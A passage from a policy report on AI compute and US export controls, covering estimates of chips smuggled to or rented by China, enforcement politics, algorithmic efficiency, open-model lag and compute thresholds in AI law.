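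US export controls have a large gap because they cover chips that move abroad or between owners abroad, but not chips in data centres in the United States. Nanos and colleagues say that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from China. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS firmer authority over remote use.

### How many chips reach China illegally

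Customs offices don't record chips as smuggled, so every total is an estimate. The most careful one, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median equals about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time and about a third of China's.

Epoch AI reached this figure from two directions. It started with a list of cases from indictments and news investigations, in which the chips that had allegedly gone missing or been diverted added up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for allegations that may be wrong and for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

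Smuggled chips ≈ alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that came to light

If two-thirds of the alleged chips reached China, the total depends mostly on what share of all smuggling came to light, which nobody can observe. Epoch AI's central guess for that share is a quarter, which gives a total of about 750,000 H100-equivalents. A share of 80% gives 235,000, and a share of 10% gives 1.9 million. Epoch AI's simulation, which treats each case separately, gives a median of 530,000.

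The other approach starts from the market inside China, where reselling the chips is legal. Journalists have counted sellers and asked about their sales. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. If 75 sellers handled 1,600 chips each, that would be 120,000 chips. About 82% of smuggled chips probably pass through such sellers, so the total number smuggled would be around 146,000, close to Epoch AI's median of 169,000 for that year. For both years together, this approach gives 700,000 H100-equivalents.

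The two methods agree fairly well, but partly because both are so imprecise, and they use several of the same cases. Earlier studies arrived at similar numbers. CNAS estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, and ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 combined. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both built on CNAS's method, so the three estimates support each other less than independent ones would.

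Smuggling seems to have grown quickly. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 480,000 H100-equivalents, three times as much as in 2024. The number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds, but many of the newer ones were Nvidia B200s, each with about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100.

### Supermicro and Megaspeed

Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power on Epoch AI's list. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing about 80,000 chips. The indictment says that $510 million worth reached China and suggests that most of the rest did too.

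The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation in Washington, cites reports that Megaspeed was the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia, with $4.6 billion worth from 2022 to 2025. These imports contained at least 136,000 chips. According to Bloomberg reporting used by Epoch AI, Nvidia found servers equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 chips would have as much computing power as about 111,000 H100s.

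The missing chips were not necessarily smuggled. Megaspeed could have stored them, sold them legally or installed them at sites that Nvidia didn't count, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none reached China. According to C4ADS, Megaspeed's ownership is so opaque that outsiders cannot tell whether people in China ultimately control it. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies to the Entity List. The listing cuts Megaspeed off from further chips but does not establish what happened to the earlier ones.

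C4ADS also searched public records for individual transactions. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million over about six months. It also found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million from 2023 to 2025. These totals are tiny compared with the two big cases, but C4ADS says they almost certainly understate the problem because it counted only chips named in the documents.

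### What trade records add

Customs data can show signs of smuggling even when no one is caught. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, a study for Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

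The $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in two known cases. One H100-equivalent cost about $18,000 in the Supermicro case, and an actual H100 cost $25,000 in an earlier one. The total would be about a fifth to a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling, which is plausible for a single route. The gap could also include ordinary servers and differences in how the two countries classify goods.

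In a higher estimate from SemiAnalysis, Nanos and colleagues say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. They base this on private supply-chain data, trade records, and a long-standing gap between the number of chips that factories ship and the number that data centres outside China report.

Nanos and colleagues cite a gap in public trade records that is weaker evidence than it looks. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. But China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so any Taiwanese server that reaches China through a third country widens the gap, whether or not it contains a restricted chip. Server prices are stronger evidence. In 2026 the average server reaching China from Taiwan through Malaysia or Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000, which an AI server can cost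 but is far more than the price of most ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026.

The SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI figures can be reconciled. Depending on the type of chip, 1.5 gigawatts would power the equivalent of about 1.2 to 1.7 million H100s. That is two to two and a half times Epoch AI's median of 660,000, but Epoch AI counted only through the end of 2025. At the Supermicro price, $11 billion would buy another 620,000 H100-equivalents, bringing the total to about 1.3 million, which is within the SemiAnalysis range. If both sources are right, about as much computing power reached China illegally in 2026 as in all earlier years together.

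ChinaTalk doubts that all the smuggled chips are useful for training. A large cluster has faults every few hours, and Nvidia does not repair chips that entered China illegally. Journalists have also found many small orders, often of only a few hundred chips. But the two largest cases involve far more hardware, so some Chinese companies may well have assembled large clusters.

### How much Chinese companies rent

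Renting may have added more computing power than smuggling. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 1.03 million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). It started from known clusters and public tenders, then added an allowance for unreported deals. The biggest uncertainty was a site in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, uses with the American company Oracle.

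*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, puts the computing power that Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. These companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, and the upper figure is the most that could be left for Chinese customers after American AI developers have taken their share. It is far too high to be a realistic estimate, but no public record rules it out. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their chips served Chinese customers, and none would say.

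The delay in sending data between countries is unlikely to stop Chinese companies from using rented chips abroad for large training runs, although ChinaTalk argues that it probably does. In training, the chips that need fast connections are all in the same data centre, and the developer only has to send data and instructions from China and fetch the finished model. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad and the difficulty of finding enough chips in one place are more likely obstacles.

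The new rule should therefore reduce training more than inference. It will hardly affect a customer with a few hundred chips, but it should stop one who wants 10,000 in a single foreign cluster unless BIS grants a licence.

### China's share of the world's AI compute

Estimates of China's share range from about 5% to 15%. Much of the disagreement is about what to count. ChinaTalk's figures show how the share grows as the definition widens, taking the world total as 20 million H100-equivalents:

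| What the total includes | H100-equivalents | Share of world |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that China made or imported legally | 1.36 million | 7% |
| The same plus smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| The same plus chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

Epoch AI's smuggling study implies a slightly smaller starting figure. It describes 300,000 H100-equivalents as a quarter of what China had made or imported legally, which would put that total at about 1.2 million. The world had about 22 million at the time, so China's share without smuggled chips was a little over 5%.

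A count by location covers the chips physically in China. It includes smuggled chips if the researcher can find them, but leaves out those that Chinese companies rent or own abroad. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes such a count, based on customs records and Chinese production. Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI compute has ended up in China and 72% in the United States.

A count by owner includes a Chinese company's data centres abroad but not the chips it rents from Oracle or anyone else. Owners have good reason not to report smuggled chips, so a count that relies on company reports will miss them. Only a count by access covers everything Chinese developers can use, but it depends on the least reliable numbers.

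China's share also depends on the unit used. Its 1.5 million H20s count as only 224,000 H100s when chips are compared by arithmetic speed, although ChinaTalk describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 for inference. Comparing chips by memory bandwidth would give China a noticeably larger share.

A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese official's claim that the country had 1.59 million petaFLOP per second of AI compute at the end of 2025. If this refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it is equivalent to 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

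For control over training, access to chips matters most, since a developer can train on a chip without owning it. American controls had kept China's share of computing power low, but 52% of what Chinese companies could use came through smuggling or rental, which the controls either forbade or did not cover.

### What stricter enforcement could change

In December 2026, Rhodium Group modelled how the American advantage in computing power over China would change under two policy scenarios, counting smuggled and rented chips in China's total.

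If Washington enforced the controls strictly, by blocking remote access and smuggling and withdrawing the H200 licences, the American advantage in computing power in 2027 would be 12-fold rather than 6-fold. Assuming the amount in the United States is the same either way, Chinese companies would lose half of the computing power they would otherwise have. ChinaTalk's breakdown for the end of 2025 suggests a loss of about the same size.

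In the other scenario, Washington makes deals that let Chinese companies rent chips, but only from large American cloud providers, which could monitor their customers and cut them off. The American advantage peaks at sevenfold in 2027 and then falls.

| American advantage in 2030 | China's chip output grows slowly | China's chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |
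| Deals with Beijing | 5 times | 3 times |

Enforcement against smuggling makes a large difference if Chinese factories do badly at making advanced chips, but the difference shrinks as they improve. It is therefore most valuable alongside effective controls on chipmaking equipment and memory. If a government relaxed those controls, its advantage would shrink even while it pursued smugglers.

In the table's scenarios, China does not catch up by 2030 under either policy. A threefold US advantage is still large, but it might not prevent a Chinese company from training a frontier model, particularly if Beijing gave one company a large share of the country's chips. The American total is divided among many companies and includes chips that serve users worldwide.

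Rhodium thinks the most likely result is a muddle rather than either scenario, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the influence of technology executives in the White House rises and falls. In both scenarios, Rhodium assumes that the United States puts an end to smuggling and unregulated rental, which has not happened yet.

### Why the controls may not last

Given the record since 2022, there is little reason to expect US export policy to be steady. The US government allowed sales of the H20 chip to China, stopped them, allowed them again after three months, and then offered China the much faster H200. None of these changes followed a discovery about what the chips could do.

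Money explains part of this. Nvidia took in almost $18 billion from H20 sales to China, and the H200 licences give the US government a share of the revenue, which is a new reason to approve sales. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports critics' warning that American companies may be helping to finance the Chinese AI that could one day replace their own. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, by contrast, argues that controls raise American companies' costs and can lose them customers abroad, and that foreign suppliers may take over the business.

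Enforcement is just as vulnerable to politics. Rhodium describes reports that the Commerce Department paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS, then delayed listing the company for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others wanted it to act. The department acted only after leaks in November about personal ties between Jensen Huang and a Megaspeed executive. Huang resigned from Nvidia, but Nanos and colleagues describe him as "back in the chair" by 4 December.

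Control over the policy had already shifted away from BIS. BIS (2026) said in its announcement of the remote-access rule that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. In *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, Stan (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Other parts of the government can therefore overrule a reluctant BIS, but they could also use that power to weaken the rule. BIS would still have to judge licence applications and find violations.

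China has its own chokepoint because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for motors, magnets and many electronic parts. In September 2025 BIS published the affiliates rule, which would have extended the Entity List automatically to any company at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later, China announced broad new controls on rare earths. After President Trump and President Xi met that autumn, both governments suspended their measures for a year.

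The affiliates rule is still on hold. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved its return from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. Without the rule, BIS has to find and list subsidiaries one at a time. This matters more for factory equipment and parts than for AI chips, where the requirement based on headquarters already covers Chinese companies abroad.

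The episode shows that Beijing can retaliate strongly enough to make Washington give up some controls. But the remote-access rule came out only days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, so fear of retaliation does not always stop Washington from adding controls. China's leverage should weaken as other countries open mines and refineries, and American leverage will weaken if China learns to make better chips.

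US export controls also depend on other governments. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea decide what their own companies may sell, and American Action Forum notes that controls in Europe and Asia have usually been looser than American ones. The foreign direct product rule lets the United States restrict those sales without their consent, but only where American technology is involved, and each use gives foreign companies a reason to remove American technology from their products. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue for a more voluntary partnership, in which democracies build AI infrastructure together while they still have a chance to pull ahead.

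Malaysia shows the limits of American pressure. In 2025 it began to require permits for shipping American AI chips, because Washington wanted it to. In October 2026 the Malaysian authorities intercepted servers with AI chips worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). This shows some willingness to enforce the permits, but the shipment was worth less than half a per cent of the gap that Juniewicz found in the trade records. The new American rule also makes Malaysian data centres apply for licences that their American competitors don't need, which may make the government less willing to do more. Checking each chip's location would make Washington less dependent on foreign customs officers.

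### Whether the United States can slow down only if China does

The controls have taken on another purpose as American developers have begun to talk about slowing their own work. Rhodium describes an argument it associates with Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls. AI systems may soon do most of the work of building their successors, which could be dangerous enough to call for limits on how fast companies proceed. But if the United States slowed down alone, China could overtake it. So, the argument goes, Washington can accept limits at home only if it also slows China by denying it computing power.

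The claim that a slower United States would soon lose its lead is the weakest step in the argument. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for the research group Forethought, that the main American advantage is about nine times as much computing power, rather than a few months of research. A country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments, and put more AI to work across its economy and armed forces. Pausing one kind of work leaves all those chips available for others, including safety research.

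With a nine-to-one advantage in computing power, American developers could use half of theirs for something else and still have more than four times as much as China. By this reasoning, the United States could slow down without tightening export controls much further, but it would still need the existing ones. With Rhodium's lowest figure for 2030, a three-to-one advantage, using half for something else would leave American developers with only one and a half times as much as China.

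Parrack considers several ways the argument could fail. China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs apart. If four American companies split a ninefold advantage equally, each would have only 2.25 times as much computing power as a single Chinese project. Export controls might fail during the slowdown, or the United States might misjudge its lead and notice too late that China had passed it.

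Jensen Huang and others reject the idea that a brief period will decide who leads in AI, because they regard AI that improves itself as a normal part of the technology's development. If they are right, the United States has less reason to slow down and less reason to make large sacrifices for controls that may speed up China's own chip industry.

Timing is also a problem, because new controls take effect slowly while a slowdown at an American company takes effect at once. Chinese companies keep the chips they already have, data centres that rent to them have until February to apply for licences, and a smuggled chip can run for years. But followers learn from the leaders' models, partly through distillation, so China would probably slow down somewhat if American companies released their models later.

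Supporters of the argument also need to decide whether the controls are meant to keep China behind or to help secure an agreement in which both countries slow down. The controls work best at keeping China behind if Washington never relaxes them. In an agreement, however, they are useful mainly as something to give up in return for Chinese limits and inspections. Beijing has little reason to accept limits on its training runs if it expects the chip controls to stay whatever it does.

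## Whether better training methods make large clusters unnecessary

Export controls limit how many chips a developer can get, but not how well it uses them. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. If these methods improve fast enough, a small cluster could soon train models that need a huge one today.

### How fast training efficiency improves

Researchers usually measure gains in training efficiency by how much less compute it takes each year to reach a fixed ability, such as a certain test score. If one model reaches the score with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another does so a year later with 3 × 10²⁴, efficiency has tripled. Better model designs, data and training settings all contribute. Cheaper chips don't, because they lower the price of each operation without reducing the number needed.

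The best-known estimate is that better algorithms triple training efficiency each year. Ho and colleagues derived it in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by fitting a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pre-training.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a Californian non-profit that works on the risks of AI, gives a much higher figure. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training. For each of several levels on a combined benchmark score, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. On the median line, the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. An average that uses the author's own weights for the levels gives 60-fold.

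Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the published estimates, and its best guess is that training efficiency improves 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The range is wide because few developers disclose their training compute. A small sample can be misleading, as two models in Epoch AI's database show. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in February 2025. Three months later, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 had the same overall score with 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two companies were probably just using different methods, but a line through these two points would imply that efficiency improves almost 4,000-fold a year.

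Statistical models can draw on more data, but they need assumptions. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. Epoch AI cites an argument that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

The estimate that algorithmic progress triples efficiency each year is probably too low for a developer trying to catch up today, because it leaves out post-training. MIRI's estimate of 60-fold a year depends on a handful of models and on subjective weights. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also thought 60 was too high and 3 too low.

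The price of running a model of a given ability has fallen faster than the compute needed to train one, but prices also fall when chips get cheaper or providers compete harder. A developer can also spend more on training so that a small model matches a larger one and is cheaper to run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an estimate based on the prices of open models only, to remove the effect of competition, and adjusted for the falling cost of hardware. With those adjustments, the estimated price decline is about threefold a year.

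### Better methods help followers and leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why cheaper training does not automatically close the gap between developers. They write a model's performance as:

Performance = algorithmic efficiency(hardware price performance(investment))

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance depends on how many operations a dollar buys (hardware price performance) and how much performance those operations produce (algorithmic efficiency). Both improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

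Such improvements have two effects, which *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had earlier described for data efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance, so those who spend the most can build more capable systems than before.

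Suppose an ability at first takes more compute than anyone can afford. As methods improve, the biggest developer reaches it, then a medium-sized company, and eventually a university group. By then, the biggest developer has moved on to abilities that nobody else has. In practice its lead can grow, because large developers have raised their spending faster than others and publish less and less about their methods.

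The leader's advantage shrinks if performance hits a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a bigger cluster has helped little with that task since. Frontier models show no general ceiling, but individual tasks may have one.

### How long a follower takes to catch up

The access effect makes it possible to estimate how long a follower needs to reach the level the leader has today:

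Years = ln(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute) ÷ ln(yearly growth in efficiency × yearly growth in follower's compute)

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1 years, if efficiency triples each year. If its compute also doubles every year, it needs ln 10 ÷ ln 6, or about 1.3 years. The table gives the time in months for other rates, including both ends of Epoch AI's range.

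| Efficiency growth per year | Follower's compute constant | Follower's compute doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 40 months | 20 months |
| 3-fold | 25 months | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 9 months |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 6 months |

This assumes that the follower learns each new method as soon as the leader does. The leader's chips also become ten times as productive over the 2.1 years in the first example, so by the time the follower reaches the leader's starting level, the leader is already above it, and the follower still has a tenth of the leader's compute.

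### How far behind followers are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Epoch AI does much the same with its own index, which combines many benchmarks. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, runs its own evaluations, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the result for DeepSeek's largest model. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, provide figures for hacking skills.

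| Source | Models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Digital Watch, on tests in April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
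| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry, hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The lag on any one day depends a lot on who released a model last. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* describes a gap that has repeatedly opened and closed. DeepSeek V3 came within two points of GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out, but by then OpenAI had released its first reasoning models.

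These figures also measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, while the calculation above estimates how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current position. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes these two measures, which can differ. Open-weight models have trailed by an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's index this year, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024. At that pace, an open-weight developer would need about seven months to reach the current frontier, although it is only four months behind by the first measure.

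### Why the lag is shorter than the calculation

Followers trail the leader by three to eight months. If efficiency only tripled each year, they would be expected to trail by 15 to 25 months. Faster progress explains part of the difference. For a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute to stay eight months behind, efficiency and compute together would have to grow 32-fold a year, which is possible if efficiency grows tenfold and training compute roughly triples. To stay four months behind, they would have to grow 1,000-fold a year, which is not believable. Followers who appear to be four months behind therefore either have more than a tenth of the leader's compute or are further behind than they look.

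MiniMax and Z.ai may well be at less of a disadvantage to OpenAI in the final training run than in research compute as a whole, because they put a larger share of that compute into the run. With the shares Denain and Wu estimated, a tenfold gap in research compute becomes about a fourfold gap in the final run for MiniMax and about an eightfold gap for Z.ai.

Followers also save compute by learning from the leaders. Epoch AI guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap severalfold, but doubts that copying methods helps followers much more than leaders, since leaders can copy methods too. If followers cut their disadvantage to threefold through these savings and by devoting a larger share of their compute to the final training run, a four-month lag requires growth of only 27-fold a year.

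There is also good evidence that public benchmarks make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and puts open models 4–6 months behind on those with public questions, but 8–10 months behind on those with private ones. Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, deliberately or not. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind fits the longer range. Raschka also notes that the leaders may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

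The most likely explanation combines all of these: efficiency is growing faster than threefold, followers have less than a tenfold disadvantage in the run itself, and the true lag is nearer to eight months than three. None of this shows that chips have stopped mattering. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the fairly steady lag to a fairly steady gap in total compute. If American developers pull further ahead in chips, the lag should grow, and the head of Z.ai has said that it may already be widening.

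### Whether the gains appear only at large scale

The calculation above assumes that an improvement is equally useful to everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023.

They began with a small modern model, undid well-known improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the tested changes cut it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the older kind of network that most language models used before 2017. Multiplying the separate results gives a factor of 21.7, so the gains overlap. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens brought the total to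 76, far below 22,000.

They then trained models of several sizes. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. If extrapolated to the size of a typical notable training run in 2023, the advantage would be about 350-fold. A second change also matters more in bigger runs. Developers used to spend most of their extra compute on larger models, until a 2022 study found that they should increase the training data just as fast. This reduces the compute needed by another factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale. With smaller improvements included, the total reduction is about 3,400-fold, and these two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

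If this is right, better methods have mostly helped those with large clusters. Epoch AI infers from the same experiments that the transformer's advantage grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern held at every scale, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would have gained 2.6 times less from switching to transformers, and one with a ten-thousandth would have gained more than 40 times less. This dependence on scale would therefore slow a large Chinese company somewhat and a university group a great deal.

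The evidence has weak points. The largest LSTM in the experiments had about 20 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that applying the results to frontier models means extrapolating over five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that allowing for improvements that grow with scale added very little to the fit with real models. Epoch AI also suspects that better data explains much of the recent progress, since models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of data, and their study ends in 2023, before reasoning models.

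*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises a different possibility, that improvements favour large runs because developers were planning larger runs and looked for methods to suit them. If so, a country short of chips might find methods that work well on small clusters, because its researchers would have a reason to look for them.

Discovering a method takes much less compute than using it in a frontier run. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examines 36 innovations. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 can do in a day and a half at 30% utilisation. A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations, though some needed many chips for a short test. Researchers limited to eight H100s, or to the compute that trained GPT-2 in 2019, could have made about half of the innovations.

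Barnett's count leaves out failed experiments and later full-scale tests, so it understates how much compute research takes. If compute use keeps rising as it has, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, with the FLOP figure excluding innovations that need hardly any operations.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Eight chips were enough to invent the transformer, but its advantage looks modest in a small test and grows with the size of the training run. A group with few chips can have excellent ideas, but it will struggle to tell which are worth a large run. If it publishes them, a developer with more chips may benefit most.

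### Kimi K3 and the legal thresholds

Some laws require extra oversight of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows how hard it is to choose that amount.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) calls it the first open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026), 104.2 billion of them are active for each token. Moonshot's token count is not public. If it was 35 trillion, the same as for LongCat-2.0, the usual rule gives:

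6 × (104.2 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Allowing another tenth for attention and other calculations that the rule leaves out gives 2.4 × 10²⁵. That is about four times Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, which came out six months earlier. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, Moonshot also says its methods were about 2.5 times as efficient as those used for K3's predecessor. So the company made its training run larger even though its methods had improved. A run of this size would keep 10,000 H100s busy for almost three months.

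President Biden's 2023 order on AI required developers to report models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same threshold in a law later that year. Training Kimi K3 took about a quarter of that many operations. Moonshot would have had to train it on about 160 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. Kimi K3 exceeds this threshold if Moonshot trained it on more than 16 trillion tokens. LongCat-2.0 comes out at 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so whether it exceeds the threshold depends on how one counts its active parameters.

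Estimates from Epoch AI show how loosely compute now tracks ability. Those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

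Two models far better than GPT-4 are below the European training compute threshold, which GPT-4 exceeds. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about the same as Grok 4 with less than a hundredth of the compute. Even GPT-5, a frontier model when it came out, was probably below the American threshold.

Lawmakers expected their thresholds to become outdated. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold as methods and hardware improve, and California's law asks a state agency to recommend updates every year. To keep covering the same ability, a threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a threshold of 10²⁶ in late 2023 should have dropped to about 4 × 10²⁴ by now, which would cover every model in the table. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, the threshold should now be 10²³, which 100 H100s can reach in 39 days, and a regulator would be supervising small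 companies and universities. To keep covering only the largest developers, the threshold has to rise with the size of their runs, and models with abilities that once seemed alarming will fall below it.

Other proposals rely less on a single compute threshold. Regulators can use compute as a first filter and then test what the model can do, which handles efficient models better but requires reliable tests. They can also consider the developer's size, as California does in part by placing stricter duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

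### Who leads, and who can reach a fixed level

Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on which of two goals a government hopes to achieve by controlling hardware. One is to decide who leads. Better training methods do little to undermine this goal, because the leader can use them too, and they may even help the developer with the most chips. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has come from the United States. A government with an advantage in chips can hope to stay ahead for as long as that advantage lasts.

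The other is to keep a particular ability, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks, out of most people's hands. Controlling hardware can only delay the spread of that ability. Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training to reach a dangerous level today. If training efficiency triples every year, a model will need only 10²⁴ FLOP to reach the same level 4.2 years from now. If efficiency rises tenfold every year, that will happen in two years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 51 days on 760 H100s, about as many as a Chinese company can rent abroad without anyone needing an American licence. If the efficiency gains depend on scale, small developers will have to wait longer, but the compute needed will still fall.

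Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments and leading developers use that delay to find out what new models can do and to prepare defences. For instance, a company could use its best model to repair software before weaker models can attack it. The delay helps less where attack is much easier than defence, which they fear is the case in parts of biotechnology.

Releasing a model's weights immediately ends the delay for everything that model can do. Training Kimi K3 took about 850,000 H100 chip-days, but at one byte per parameter the finished model fits in the memory of 35 H100s, or five ordinary servers. British and American government testers found that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It was still better than earlier open-weight models, and it helped with attacks without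 refusing. AISI had measured a hacking lag of 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models and 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2.

Export controls do not stop Chinese developers from downloading published weights, even if they stop every Chinese company from training at the frontier. Amazon's Ergo, an American model, was about six months behind the best closed models when its weights were released, and anyone can download them without having owned the chips that trained it. How long a dangerous ability stays with a few companies may therefore depend less on chips than on which developers keep publishing their weights. Developers have often changed their minds about this. Epoch AI notes that Meta and Alibaba have leaned towards closed models after years of releasing open ones, while Baidu has gone the other way.

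## Whether training can be spread over many sites and escape notice

Some advances in training reduce how much computation a model needs. Others reduce how closely the chips have to work together, so a developer could train a large model without a large site. That would make training harder to control, because a government can spot one enormous data centre much more easily than many ordinary ones.

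### One company or many owners

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company links several data centres and runs the whole process. In decentralised training, many owners contribute chips and no central body coordinates them.

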